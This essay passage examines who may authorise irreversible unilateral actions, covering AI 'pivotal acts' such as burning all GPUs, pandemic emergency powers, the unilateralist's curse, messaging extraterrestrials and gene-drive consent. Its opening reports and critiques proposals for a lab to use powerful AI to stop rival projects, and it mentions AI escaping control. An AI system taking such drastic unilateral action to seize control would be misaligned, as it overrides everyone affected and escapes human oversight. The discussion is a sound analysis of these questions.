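Some people who work on AI safety have proposed that a private laboratory use emergency power because they worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AGI could kill everyone, uses the term "pivotal act" for a single drastic step that would put humanity out of danger. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the processors that developers use to train AI.

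In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) reports that he had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build AGI safely should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the other projects were allowed to continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe version.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, largely accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a laboratory will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who could then help regulate the technology. He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who fear sabotage will race harder and take more risks, and a company that hires people willing to attack its competitors may find them hard to trust. Critch still wants someone other than the laboratories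 building AGI to develop equipment for shutting down AI that escapes control.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that several states and companies each build and control part of a shutdown system. Yudkowsky replied that someone would still have to monitor the world's computers and use force against countries that refused, so the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. This is a fair objection, and Critch does not claim that his approach will succeed. The plan would still involve coercion, but more than one institution would have to agree to it.

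Another commenter said that people who favour pivotal acts are simply more pessimistic about persuading governments. That may be true, but while an emergency can excuse a laboratory that has no time to ask for permission, one that acted because it expected a refusal would be overruling everyone else, trusting its own judgment more than theirs.

A pivotal act would also be riskier than an ordinary halt. The laboratory would stop other projects with its own extremely powerful AI system, and Yudkowsky himself argues that no system capable of this would be weak enough to be safe. Factories could eventually replace the processors, but only if the laboratory let them, so the act might permanently settle who controls AI.

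### How pandemic powers ended

The Covid-19 pandemic provides evidence on whether governments give up emergency powers. The University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* (2021) found as many declarations in that wave as in the whole preceding decade. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* describes a review of orders from nearly 60 democratic governments. More than 90 per cent of the orders had expiry dates. Most were set to last between 15 days and three months, but the range was from seven days in New Zealand to two years in the United Kingdom. Nearly all of these countries then extended their emergency powers.

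An extension was not necessarily an abuse, because the virus was still spreading. But an expiry date only forces someone to decide again, and Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* finds that its value depends on a serious review. Some governments lifted their restrictions but kept the state of emergency, according to the O'Neill Institute's *It's Time to Reconsider State of Emergency Declarations for Sustained Crises*. An article from Temple University calls this kind of difficulty an "exit problem", in which laws set out how to declare an emergency but give too little guidance on how to end it.

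Even so, many of the powers ended. Most temporary parts of Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and the United States ended its national Covid emergency in April 2023. Other emergencies have lasted much longer. Hungary declared one over migration in 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reports that the government extended it to the end of 2026 although the conditions for it no longer existed. In November, EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reported that the country had ended its emergency regime.

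Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters and found that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare emergencies more easily. They also found, unexpectedly, that disasters killed more people where constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. They thought the most likely explanation for the higher death tolls was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

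These findings give little reason to trust a government that promises to act only briefly. Even if a curfew lasts longer than promised, though, people can go out again as soon as the government lifts it.

### A halt and a release

Suppose health ministers in two countries act without first asking their parliaments. One orders a laboratory to stop work for 90 days after inspectors learn that it is about to create a mirror bacterium. The other orders the release of a gene drive after a new mosquito-borne disease breaks out.

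| Test | 90-day halt | Gene-drive release |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Met if the laboratory could succeed within days | Doubtful, because the drive spreads slowly |
| Necessity | Met if the laboratory refuses to wait | Not met while insecticide, nets or sterile mosquitoes could work |
| Proportionality | Costs three months of research | Permanently changes a species, perhaps in several countries |
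| Expiry | Work can resume on day 91 | Permission can expire, but the drive remains |
| Ratification | Parliament can overrule the minister and let work resume | Parliament can punish the minister or compensate victims |

The release fails the test of imminence because a gene drive spreads slowly. A drive released at low frequency might need two years to reach a whole population, so a month of parliamentary debate would lengthen the wait for its full effect by only about 4 per cent. Sterile mosquitoes would be a better emergency measure, since they leave no descendants and the programme ends when the releases stop.

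The two orders also differ in how certain the minister has to be that the emergency is real. Let p be the probability that it is, and suppose that acting then prevents a loss of 10. If the halt costs 1 in any case, it is worth ordering when

10p > 1, or p > 0.1.

If the release does lasting damage of 30 when the alarm turns out to be false, it is worth ordering only when

10p > 30(1 − p), or p > 0.75.

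The figures are invented, but any release that would do great and lasting damage if the alarm proved false needs much stronger evidence than a halt that would do little harm. Under Schmitt's model, the minister who wants to act would also estimate p.

A halt can still do irreversible harm. If the laboratory were testing a treatment for a fatal disease, some patients might die during the 90 days. If officials destroyed the laboratory's samples and records, the halt would be hard to reverse. A minister who renewed the order every three months could also turn it into a ban without a vote. A halt therefore needs a short term, compensation if the alarm proves false, and a rule that the official who ordered it cannot renew it.

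Ratification works best when a refusal would still change something. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge imprisonment in court, in 1861, and Congress authorized the suspension two years later. If Congress had refused, it could at least have demanded the prisoners' release. After a pivotal act, the people entitled to judge the laboratory might have no power over it.

If an irreversible release were the only way to stop a plague from killing most of humanity within days, the scientists who carried it out would probably be right to do so. They would have an excuse for acting without a mandate, much as Locke's officials do when they pull down the house, but they should still have to disclose their evidence and face an independent inquiry.

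Such cases should be rare, because irreversible technologies usually take years to develop. A team that can release a gene drive in an emergency has had years to ask for conditional permission. Parliament could decide in advance which dangers would justify a release, what tests the drive must pass and who has to confirm the emergency. Neighbouring countries could agree to the same conditions. Schmitt would object that nobody can foresee every emergency. For unforeseen emergencies, the law could let officials stop an activity for a few weeks but require a vote before they released anything.

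## Who must agree before one actor commits everyone, as in messaging other civilizations?

A minister who orders a release in an emergency at least holds public office, but some other irreversible decisions are open to anyone with the right equipment. Many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but there were hardly any until 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and it made no difference how many other landowners would have advised against importing them.

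*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When several actors can each take an action alone, whoever thinks most highly of it decides for all of them, so the action happens too often, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

### How the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose that N actors are each considering an action, and that all of them want what is best for everyone. The action has a true value V, which none of them knows. Each makes an independent estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative and each actor has a probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

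P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Let V be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor makes the wrong choice only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The chance that at least one actor acts is 0.58 with five actors and 0.97 with twenty. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, much as large juries do well under Condorcet's theorem, but the highest estimate tends to get further from it. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth wins and pays too much.

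A majority vote would prevent most of these mistakes, because at least three of the five actors would have to make the same one, which has a probability of only 0.03. Requiring all five to agree would prevent even more harmful actions, but it would also block many good ones. If V is +1, each actor has a 0.16 probability of thinking the action harmful, and a single objection blocks it.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good action (V = +1) does not |
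|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 0.01% |
| One actor chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the same curse applies in reverse when any one actor can veto a decision. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes only protect national interests, but governments often defend their vetoes as good for everyone. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, for instance, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

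With an irreversible action, a wrong veto is usually easier to correct than a wrong approval. Suppose the five actors make fresh, independent estimates every year. Within five years, an action worth +1 has a 94 per cent chance of going ahead if all of them must agree, while an action worth −1 has a 99 per cent chance if any one of them may act. The veto mostly causes delay, though delay can also do harm.

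These figures depend on how much the actors know and how independent their judgments are. If the standard deviation of the errors is 3 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of the five wrongly acts rises from 58 to 90 per cent, and even a majority is wrong 27 per cent of the time. If all five make the same error, the harmful action has the same chance of going ahead under every rule in the table.

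### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, people in such a situation who are acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone or to block others alone. They should hold back just enough that the group no longer acts too often or too rarely. They can do this in three ways.

The most obvious remedy is to deliberate, sharing data and reasoning before anyone acts. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates, they would take the harmful action only about 1 per cent of the time. But actors may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. If they disagree about whether to publish a dangerous discovery, telling everyone about it in order to deliberate could cause the harm they are trying to avoid.

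Actors can also adjust their beliefs without talking to anyone. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else would act, and in that case the actor's own estimate is the highest in the group and therefore probably too high. Sensible bidders in an auction correct for the same problem by bidding less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for an action that is as likely to be good as bad, with true values spread as widely as the errors. A lone actor should act on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

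This caution has a surprisingly small downside. Four actors who use a threshold of 1 will take an action worth −1 about 9 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent, and will still take an action worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time. But real actors have to guess how many others there are and how unreliable everyone's estimates are, and an actor who is too optimistic about the action may well be too optimistic in these guesses too.

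The third way is to defer to a group procedure while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Actors might obey existing laws or hold a majority vote among everyone able to take the action. If they can't organise a vote, each could imagine how it would go and act on that result. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research before Asilomar did something similar by waiting for a joint decision. But national laws may not be enough, because if each country makes its own, the most permissive country decides for the rest.

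### Do lone actors do more good than harm?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he imagines a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on for testing even if competitors would drop it, because later trials are there to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs should likewise try ideas that most people consider worthless, because everyone benefits from the few that succeed, even though most will fail.

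Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there is a small chance of enormous harm, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new. For example, governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect pollution, so the people who put lead in petrol should have been much more careful. His distinction is helpful because it depends on whether anyone can catch a mistake later, as a drug trial can, whereas no later testing would have removed Austin's rabbits.

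The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that dissenters drive progress and already face plenty of pressure to conform, including lawsuits, lost funding and prison. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Both were right to dissent, but neither is a strong counterexample. Hospitals could have abandoned handwashing if it had done no good. Slaveholders opposed Tubman because they wanted something different, whereas the curse concerns people who share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it.

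Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since unpopular individuals started much of what people now consider progress. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun.

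They suggest several explanations. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. Scholars may once have deferred to authority so much that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Or the pursuit of science may have been, in effect, one long gamble that humanity was lucky to win.

If people still defer too much, discouraging lone action could make things worse, but if lone action has turned out well by luck, its record is no reason to continue it. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists now defer less than they used to because originality wins prizes. Even a very good record would be weak evidence about irreversible actions if people could have abandoned most of the past experiments. One commenter on the essay offered a reasonable compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Under that rule, Galileo could have kept arguing,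 but Austin could not have released his rabbits in Australia on his own authority.

### Accuracy and permission

In the model, everyone shares the same aim, so they can disagree only about the facts. In real disputes, the parties' aims often differ. One country might cool the planet to save its harvests even though its neighbour will lose rain, and both may estimate the effects correctly. The first country has then made no mistake, and adjusting its beliefs would not change its choice. The neighbour objects because it bears the harm and had no say in the decision.

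Lifting the curse doesn't give anyone the right to decide, either. Bostrom and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, with the rule that only the tallest person able to take an action may decide whether to take it. In the five-actor example, this rule would cut the chance of a harmful action from 58 to 16 per cent, but being the tallest doesn't give a person authority to decide for others. Similarly, five laboratories that settle a question by majority vote will make fewer mistakes than five that act separately, but people outside the laboratories will not have authorized the decision.

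Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem without trying to solve it. They imagine a project that three actors are able to carry out. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect are against it. A vote among the three would approve the project. Such a vote may also be biased towards action, because people who thought the project a bad idea never acquired the means to carry it out. They also doubt whether a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote.

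Better coordination within a small group can harm outsiders. The 2013 draft gives the example of mafia bosses who run a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. If each defers to the others, the cartel survives and everyone else is worse off.

### Messages already sent

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) only listen for signals. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) describes messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) as a commons problem in which individuals may decide the course of history for everyone, even if the risk is slight.

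In 1974 the American astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. About four people composed it (Hatfield and Trueblood, *SETI and Democracy*, 2020). A reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years, so the message put hardly anyone then alive at risk. Even so, Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, asked the International Astronomical Union to denounce such transmissions (Centauri Dreams, *Wrestling with METI*, 2017).

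Later senders involved more people. In 2008, half a million users of the social network Bebo took part in submitting and voting on the content of a transmission called "A Message From Earth". They were fewer than one in 10,000 of the people on Earth. They chose only the message's content, and nobody had asked the rest of the world whether to send one.

Transmitting has become cheap enough for small groups. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) describes a message that cost about $100,000, much of it from small donations. About 20 people helped to send it, and two wrote it. As costs fall, more groups can afford to transmit, which increases N in the model. If 50 groups each had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to send a dangerous message, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 per cent. Some senders don't fit the model, because their messages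 were advertisements.

The argument became much more heated in February 2015, when researchers at the SETI Institute were considering powerful transmissions to nearby stars. Opponents issued a statement saying that nobody should send a message before a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion". According to an account published by the SETI League, Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak had proposed the transmissions, and the institute rejected their proposal. Vakoch then founded METI International to pursue the idea.

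One scientist who signed the statement explained why in HuffPost. The first reason was "Nobody elected us", and the scientist wanted the UN General Assembly to set the rules. The signer added that scientists could debate all the other reasons, but not that one. This objection separates permission from accuracy more clearly than the model does, because it would still apply even if an astronomer knew that a message would be safe.

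In 2017 METI International and its partners transmitted to Luyten's Star, which is about 12 light years away, close enough that a reply could arrive within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley quoted by NASA Watch, compared the transmission to shouting in a forest before you know whether there are tigers.

### The arguments for speaking and for waiting

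David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer, has campaigned for years against unauthorised messages. In comments quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Think Before Talk*, he accuses the senders of arrogance for claiming to shout on behalf of Earth without consulting anybody. He also argues that they are betting on every advanced species being altruistic. He supports listening and doesn't object to drafting messages without sending them.

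Brin also thinks the silence so far is a reason for caution. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he argues that something unknown is keeping our part of the galaxy quieter than astronomers expected. Other civilizations may have a good reason to hide, or there may be nobody there, in which case messages are harmless and useless. We can't tell from the silence which explanation is right, though it does make further listening worthwhile.

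Vakoch replies that the younger side should speak first, because older civilizations would find it easier to understand us than we would to understand them. Brin quotes this argument in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014). Vakoch also says that people who listen are already inviting replies, because once astronomers announce a signal, nobody will be able to stop others from answering it. This is probably true, but astronomers may never have a signal to announce, and the difficulty of controlling replies is hardly a reason to send first messages without permission.

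His third reply is that "We have already yelled". The Taipei Times (2015) reported his estimate that a civilization 300 years ahead of ours could detect our television signals from 500 light years away. His estimate may be right, but regular television broadcasts began only in the 1930s, so the earliest have travelled less than 100 light years and cannot yet have reached anyone 500 light years away.

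### Has radio leakage already revealed us?

The most careful comparison comes from Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*. The greatest distance r at which a given receiver can detect a signal is proportional to

√(PG / Bν),

where P is the transmitter's power, G measures how tightly it focuses the beam, B is the range of frequencies the signal occupies, and ν is its main frequency. A powerful, focused signal in a narrow band therefore carries furthest. They calculated r for a receiver with an area of one square kilometre, much larger than any single dish on Earth.

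| Source | Share of time transmitting | Greatest detectable distance (light years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and television content | All | 0.03 |
| One television station's carrier wave | All | 50 |
| American military radar | 10% | 60,000 |
| Arecibo radar, narrow band | 1% | 200,000 |
| Evpatoria transmitter in Crimea, narrow band | 0.1% | 20,000 |
| Lone Signal's messages | 10% | 1.5 |

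People make contradictory claims about radio leakage from Earth because they are describing different signals. Coffee or Die reports that the signal from a television show fades below the background noise soon after leaving the solar system. That is true of the picture, but the carrier wave, a steady tone that reveals a transmitter without carrying a picture, is detectable much further away. Radar is detectable further still, but each beam covers only a small patch of sky for a short time, so the beams may have missed many stars entirely.

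Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that the messages sent so far were harder to detect than Earth's ordinary radio leakage and added almost no risk. Lone Signal, a messaging company, paid for the study and asked for its transmitter to be included. The researchers declared that they had worked independently, and their result does little to promote the company. Even a very large receiver at the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light years away, could not detect Lone Signal's messages.

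This weakens Vakoch's argument from leakage. A message that is harder to detect than leakage adds little danger, but also little chance of contact. A message strong enough to improve that chance reveals more than leakage already has, so we can't infer from leakage that it is safe. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) describes deliberate messages as far more likely to be detected than leakage. That could be true of a powerful signal repeatedly aimed at one star, but it isn't true of most past attempts.

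For such signals, Haqq-Misra and colleagues could not say whether transmitting would be worthwhile. Its value is roughly

p × M + benefits on Earth − costs,

where p is the chance that someone detects the message and M is the average value to humanity of whatever follows. They declined to estimate either number, because nobody has any evidence about how extraterrestrials behave. The unilateralist's curse is at its worst in exactly this situation. With almost nothing to constrain the estimates, the highest could be wildly wrong, and the person who holds it may own a transmitter.

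Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *One In A Billion?*, agreed with Brin that groups should not each decide for themselves, and asked whether we should also cut back on accidental signals. The loudest then came from Arecibo's radar, which stopped when the telescope collapsed in 2020. His question is a fair test of consistency, since no public procedure authorized those signals as messages either. But astronomical radars track asteroids that might hit the Earth, and military radars warn of missiles. People might reasonably accept a small risk for those benefits but not for a greeting.

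Waiting ten years before sending a message would make little difference. A message to a star 100 light years away could bring no reply for 200 years, so a ten-year discussion would lengthen the exchange by 5 per cent. Meanwhile, better telescopes might find signs of life or technology on planets around nearby stars. Vakoch could fairly answer that if every civilization waits for another to speak, none will ever hear anything. That is a good objection to waiting forever, but it doesn't rule out spending ten years looking first.

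### Who should decide?

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, thought supporters and opponents of messaging were closer than they seemed. In the National Space Society's *METI International Special* (2017), he described both sides as agreeing that consultation should come before any message but disagreeing about the level at which it should happen. That disagreement is most of the problem, since a workshop of astronomers and a vote of the UN General Assembly could both count as consultation.

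In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), Billingham and Benford called for international symposia that would include non-experts. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio astronomer who sent several messages from Evpatoria, also thought the question was beyond the competence of SETI specialists. But in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* he proposed a METI institute to study it, which would mean asking a different group of specialists.

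Hatfield and Trueblood, an astrophysicist and a legal scholar at Oxford, asked the public. In September 2019 the polling company Survation put a question to about 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom for them. It described scientists receiving an unmistakable message from a distant planet and asked how humanity should determine its response:

| Preferred method | Share |
|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39% |
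| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Scientists were the most popular choice by a wide margin, but partly because the other votes were split among representatives, a referendum and an assembly. Those three together attracted 37 per cent, almost as many as scientists did. Support for scientists also rose with education, from 34 per cent among people with the fewest qualifications to 48 per cent among those with the most. When asked how they would vote in a worldwide referendum on replying, 56 per cent said they would vote to make contact and 13 per cent said they would vote against.

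The survey measures what people in one country find acceptable, which is legitimacy in the sociological sense. British adults can't give scientists permission to answer on behalf of people in India or Brazil. The question also concerned a reply to a known sender, and people might be less willing to let scientists transmit when no signal has been received.

Hatfield and Trueblood argue that whether to send a message is partly a matter of political judgment, and they don't conclude that scientists should decide alone. They recommend a process led by scientists from different parts of the world, with polls, citizens' assemblies and perhaps some elected politicians who specialise in science. This would include many more views than any message sent so far. The proposal leaves open what would happen if the scientists wanted to transmit and the assemblies did not.

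### The declaration of June 2026

The closest thing to an international rule comes from the International Academy of Astronautics, an association of space specialists. Its first declaration, in 1989, called for international consultations before anyone replied to a signal and left the procedures to a separate agreement. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the declaration as a voluntary framework.

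A draft supplement followed in 1995, but no government adopted it. Garrett and colleagues describe the draft as dealing with replies, while Brin maintains, in a statement on the SETI League website, that its whole purpose was to require consultation before first messages. Hatfield and Trueblood quote one version that supports Brin. Under that version, no state should send any communication before consultations, and states should not cooperate with people who tried to evade this requirement.

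The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) covers only replies. Under the declaration, researchers who confirm a signal should take part in consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." A footnote excludes the "separate and distinct subject" of messaging before a confirmed detection, so the declaration would not discourage anyone from messaging a nearby star if no signal had been detected.

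If the aim is to prevent one group from committing everyone, first messages need rules more than replies do. The senders of a detected signal have already shown that they exist, and astronomers might learn something about them before deciding whether to answer. A first message is sent without that knowledge. The SETI committee's rules omit first messages, which leaves them unregulated, though one could argue that the committee should not regulate a different activity.

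No one can enforce the rule on replies either. The Academy has no power over governments or telescope owners, and the declaration sets no penalties. Garrett and colleagues explain that the drafters decided against having organizations sign it because they preferred to make it a shared responsibility of the SETI community. An observatory could still refuse to let its staff transmit, and researchers who ignored the declaration might lose their colleagues' respect, but neither would stop a wealthy enthusiast with a private transmitter.

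In August 2025 the drafters sent a draft to more than 350 people outside their committee, most of them SETI researchers, and received 30 responses. The committee then voted to approve the final text, and the Academy's board ratified it. That is a reasonable way for specialists to agree to hold back, but it would be a poor way to authorize a reply on behalf of humanity, which the declaration isn't meant to do. The procedures for a real consultation still await a separate agreement, as they did in 1989, and the text doesn't specify whose objection would be enough to prevent a reply.

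Vakoch welcomed the distinction between replies and first messages. He predicted in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) that a confirmed detection would finally get the United Nations' attention and make it possible to convene a globally representative assembly. Until then, he said, experts should go ahead and try to make first contact. He is probably right that governments won't spend much time on the subject before there is a signal. But their lack of interest doesn't give experts permission to go ahead, and the experts might already have started the conversation by the time his assembly met.

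Haqq-Misra and colleagues think that a ban on all transmissions would be impossible to police, but that weak ones hardly matter. Governments could instead require permission only for messages that are easier to detect than Earth's ordinary radio leakage. This rule would be easier to enforce because few transmitters are powerful enough to send such messages, and they are large and hard to hide. If every country that has one adopted the rule, they could prevent strong messages without waiting for the rest of the world. Permitting a strong message would need much wider agreement, because the countries without these transmitters would be just as exposed to any reply.

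## Who can consent to releasing a gene drive?

People in the village where researchers released gene-drive mosquitoes would live with them first, and people in neighbouring countries might live with them later. Researchers could therefore ask permission from a household, the village, a government or the whole world. Whom they should ask depends largely on how far the drive would spread and whether anyone could stop it.

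### How a homing drive copies itself

An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A homing drive, the type that researchers have developed furthest against malaria, passes to more of them because it copies itself from one chromosome to the other. It carries the gene for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, and a guide that directs Cas9 to one site in the genome. If a mosquito inherits the drive only from its mother, Cas9 cuts the father's chromosome at the matching site in the cells that make the mosquito's sperm or eggs. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the mother's chromosome, including the drive, so almost all the sperm or eggs carry it.

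Let q be the share of chromosomes that carry the drive, and let c be the conversion rate, the proportion of ordinary chromosomes that the drive converts in mosquitoes with one copy. If mosquitoes mate at random, q² of them have two copies and 2q(1 − q) have one. Those with one copy pass the drive to (1 + c)/2 of their offspring. If the drive does its carriers no harm, its share in the next generation is

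q² + 2q(1 − q)(1 + c)/2 = q(1 + c(1 − q)).

An ordinary gene has c = 0, so its share stays the same. With c = 0.95, a drive that starts at 1 per cent nearly doubles each generation at first:

| Generation | Chromosomes with the drive | Mosquitoes with at least one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | 43% |
| 7 | 65% | 88% |
| 9 | 98% | More than 99% |

The formula assumes that all the mosquitoes live in one place, so the drive would take longer to spread across a country. Within a single village, most mosquitoes would still lack the drive after five generations, but hardly any would after nine. Residents who wanted to see the first effects before deciding would have only a few months to do so.

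Natural selection would not reliably remove a harmful drive either. If mosquitoes with one copy leave a fraction s fewer offspring than others, the frequency of a rare drive changes by a factor of about (1 − s)(1 + c) each generation, where c is the fraction of normal gene copies the drive converts in their reproductive cells. With c = 0.95, the drive still spreads even if these mosquitoes leave 48 per cent fewer offspring.

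### Designs that fade or can be undone

Developers use this ability to spread for two purposes. A suppression drive reduces the number of mosquitoes, for example by making females sterile. A modification drive leaves the mosquitoes alive but adds a gene that stops them from transmitting malaria. People who object to eliminating a species may prefer modification, but a modification drive has to stay in the wild indefinitely to keep working, whereas a suppression drive disappears if it eliminates its host.

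Either kind of drive can fail if mosquitoes become resistant to it. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends instead of copying the drive, which may change the site so that Cas9 can no longer cut it. If the altered gene still works, mosquitoes that have it can outbreed those carrying a drive that harms survival or reproduction. Researchers at Imperial College London therefore aimed a suppression drive at *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally. Most changes to the target site make females sterile, so resistant mosquitoes have trouble spreading. But better protection against resistance also makes a drive harder to stop. A poorly designed drive could leave behind mosquitoes resistant to a better drive aimed at the same site.

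Other designs limit the spread from the start:

| Design | After the releases stop | How people could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Homing drive | It keeps spreading | Release a second drive or a gene that blocks the first |
| Threshold drive | It persists where it is common and dies out where it is rare | Release enough ordinary mosquitoes |
| Daisy-chain drive | It spreads for some generations, then fades | Mostly by waiting |
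| Self-limiting mosquitoes without a drive | The added gene fades within a few generations | Mostly by waiting |

One kind of threshold drive works because mosquitoes with one modified and one ordinary chromosome leave few offspring. If the two pure types are equally healthy, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the more common type replaces the other because its members more often mate with their own kind. A few modified mosquitoes that fly across a border will die out, and a village that changes its mind can get rid of the rest by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes. The first release is expensive because it also has to exceed the threshold. That may be practical on an island but not across the whole of tropical Africa.

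A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it gradually disappears, and the others then disappear in turn. Threshold and daisy-chain drives would greatly reduce the number of people whose permission matters, but researchers have studied them mainly in models and laboratories.

The company Oxitec already releases self-limiting mosquitoes without a drive. Rosen (2026), in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, describes a strain with a gene that kills females young and that males pass on for a few generations. She reports that sustained releases of the company's mosquitoes cut one wild population in the Cayman Islands by 80 per cent and another in Brazil by about 95 per cent. But mosquitoes can return when the releases end. The United States used sterile males to eliminate the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living cattle, but the fly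 was back in Texas in June 2026.

A second drive that overwrote the first would leave engineered DNA in the mosquitoes and would not bring back other species that had declined in the meantime. It would also need its own permission, and somebody would have to build and test it before the first release.

### Why individual consent does not fit

Requiring every resident's consent would give each household a veto over the release, because nobody can keep the mosquitoes away from the houses that refuse. Individual consent still matters for some of the research, such as taking blood samples or collecting mosquitoes in someone's bedroom, but consent to those procedures does not cover the release.

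For the release itself, researchers and governments have proposed asking larger groups:

| Who agrees | Who is left out | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| The release village | Dissenters, and villages the drive reaches later | Sends the team to look for another village |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities that may be affected | Others who live in the area | Depends on national law |
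| The national government | People in neighbouring countries | Stops a release at home, but not a drive that arrives from abroad |
| A regional body | Countries that have not joined | Binds its members, if they have given it that power |
| All parties to a global treaty | Countries outside it, and people whose governments ignore them | Could let one distant government block a release |

One village's agreement is the easiest to obtain, but it covers very few of the people affected. Suppose a drive spreads 10 kilometres a year in every direction, and there is one village for every 25 square kilometres. After ten years it will have covered about 31,400 square kilometres and more than 1,250 villages, only one of which agreed to the release. If researchers had asked all of them first, at least one would almost certainly have refused. The village where the mosquitoes are released deserves a special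 say because it has to host the research team and will face any early problems. It has a good claim to refuse to be the starting point, but it cannot consent for the others.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

No village has yet had to decide whether to consent to a gene drive release. The nearest examples come from Burkina Faso, where Target Malaria, a research consortium whose main funder is the Gates Foundation, began work in 2012. On 1 July 2019 it released about 6,400 genetically modified male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. They were sterile and had no gene drive. The researchers wanted to learn how long the mosquitoes lived and how far they flew, not to reduce malaria.

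The team asked the village for a collective agreement after several years of meetings. In 2018 the campaign organization ETC Group released a film, *A Question of Consent*, in which local people said the project had not informed them properly. GeneWatch UK and the African Centre for Biodiversity objected to the trial itself, arguing that it was unethical to expose villagers to even a small risk in a trial that would not protect them.

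The lack of protection against malaria seems a weaker objection to the trial than the lack of information. Male mosquitoes don't bite, sterile ones leave no descendants, and people can reasonably agree to help with research that may benefit others later. But villagers who agreed because they expected the trial to reduce malaria would have misunderstood it.

Agreement to a trial without a drive can't count as agreement to one with a drive, even if the same village hosts both. Gradual trials give people time to learn, but residents who have seen two harmless releases may accept a third without much thought, even though it would be the first that nobody could reverse.

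### Can the developer run the engagement?

The developer has practical reasons to organise discussions with villagers. Its staff know the mosquitoes best, have worked in the area for years and need to hear about local problems. If a regulator expects the developer to show that the village agrees, someone on the project has to explain it to the villagers.

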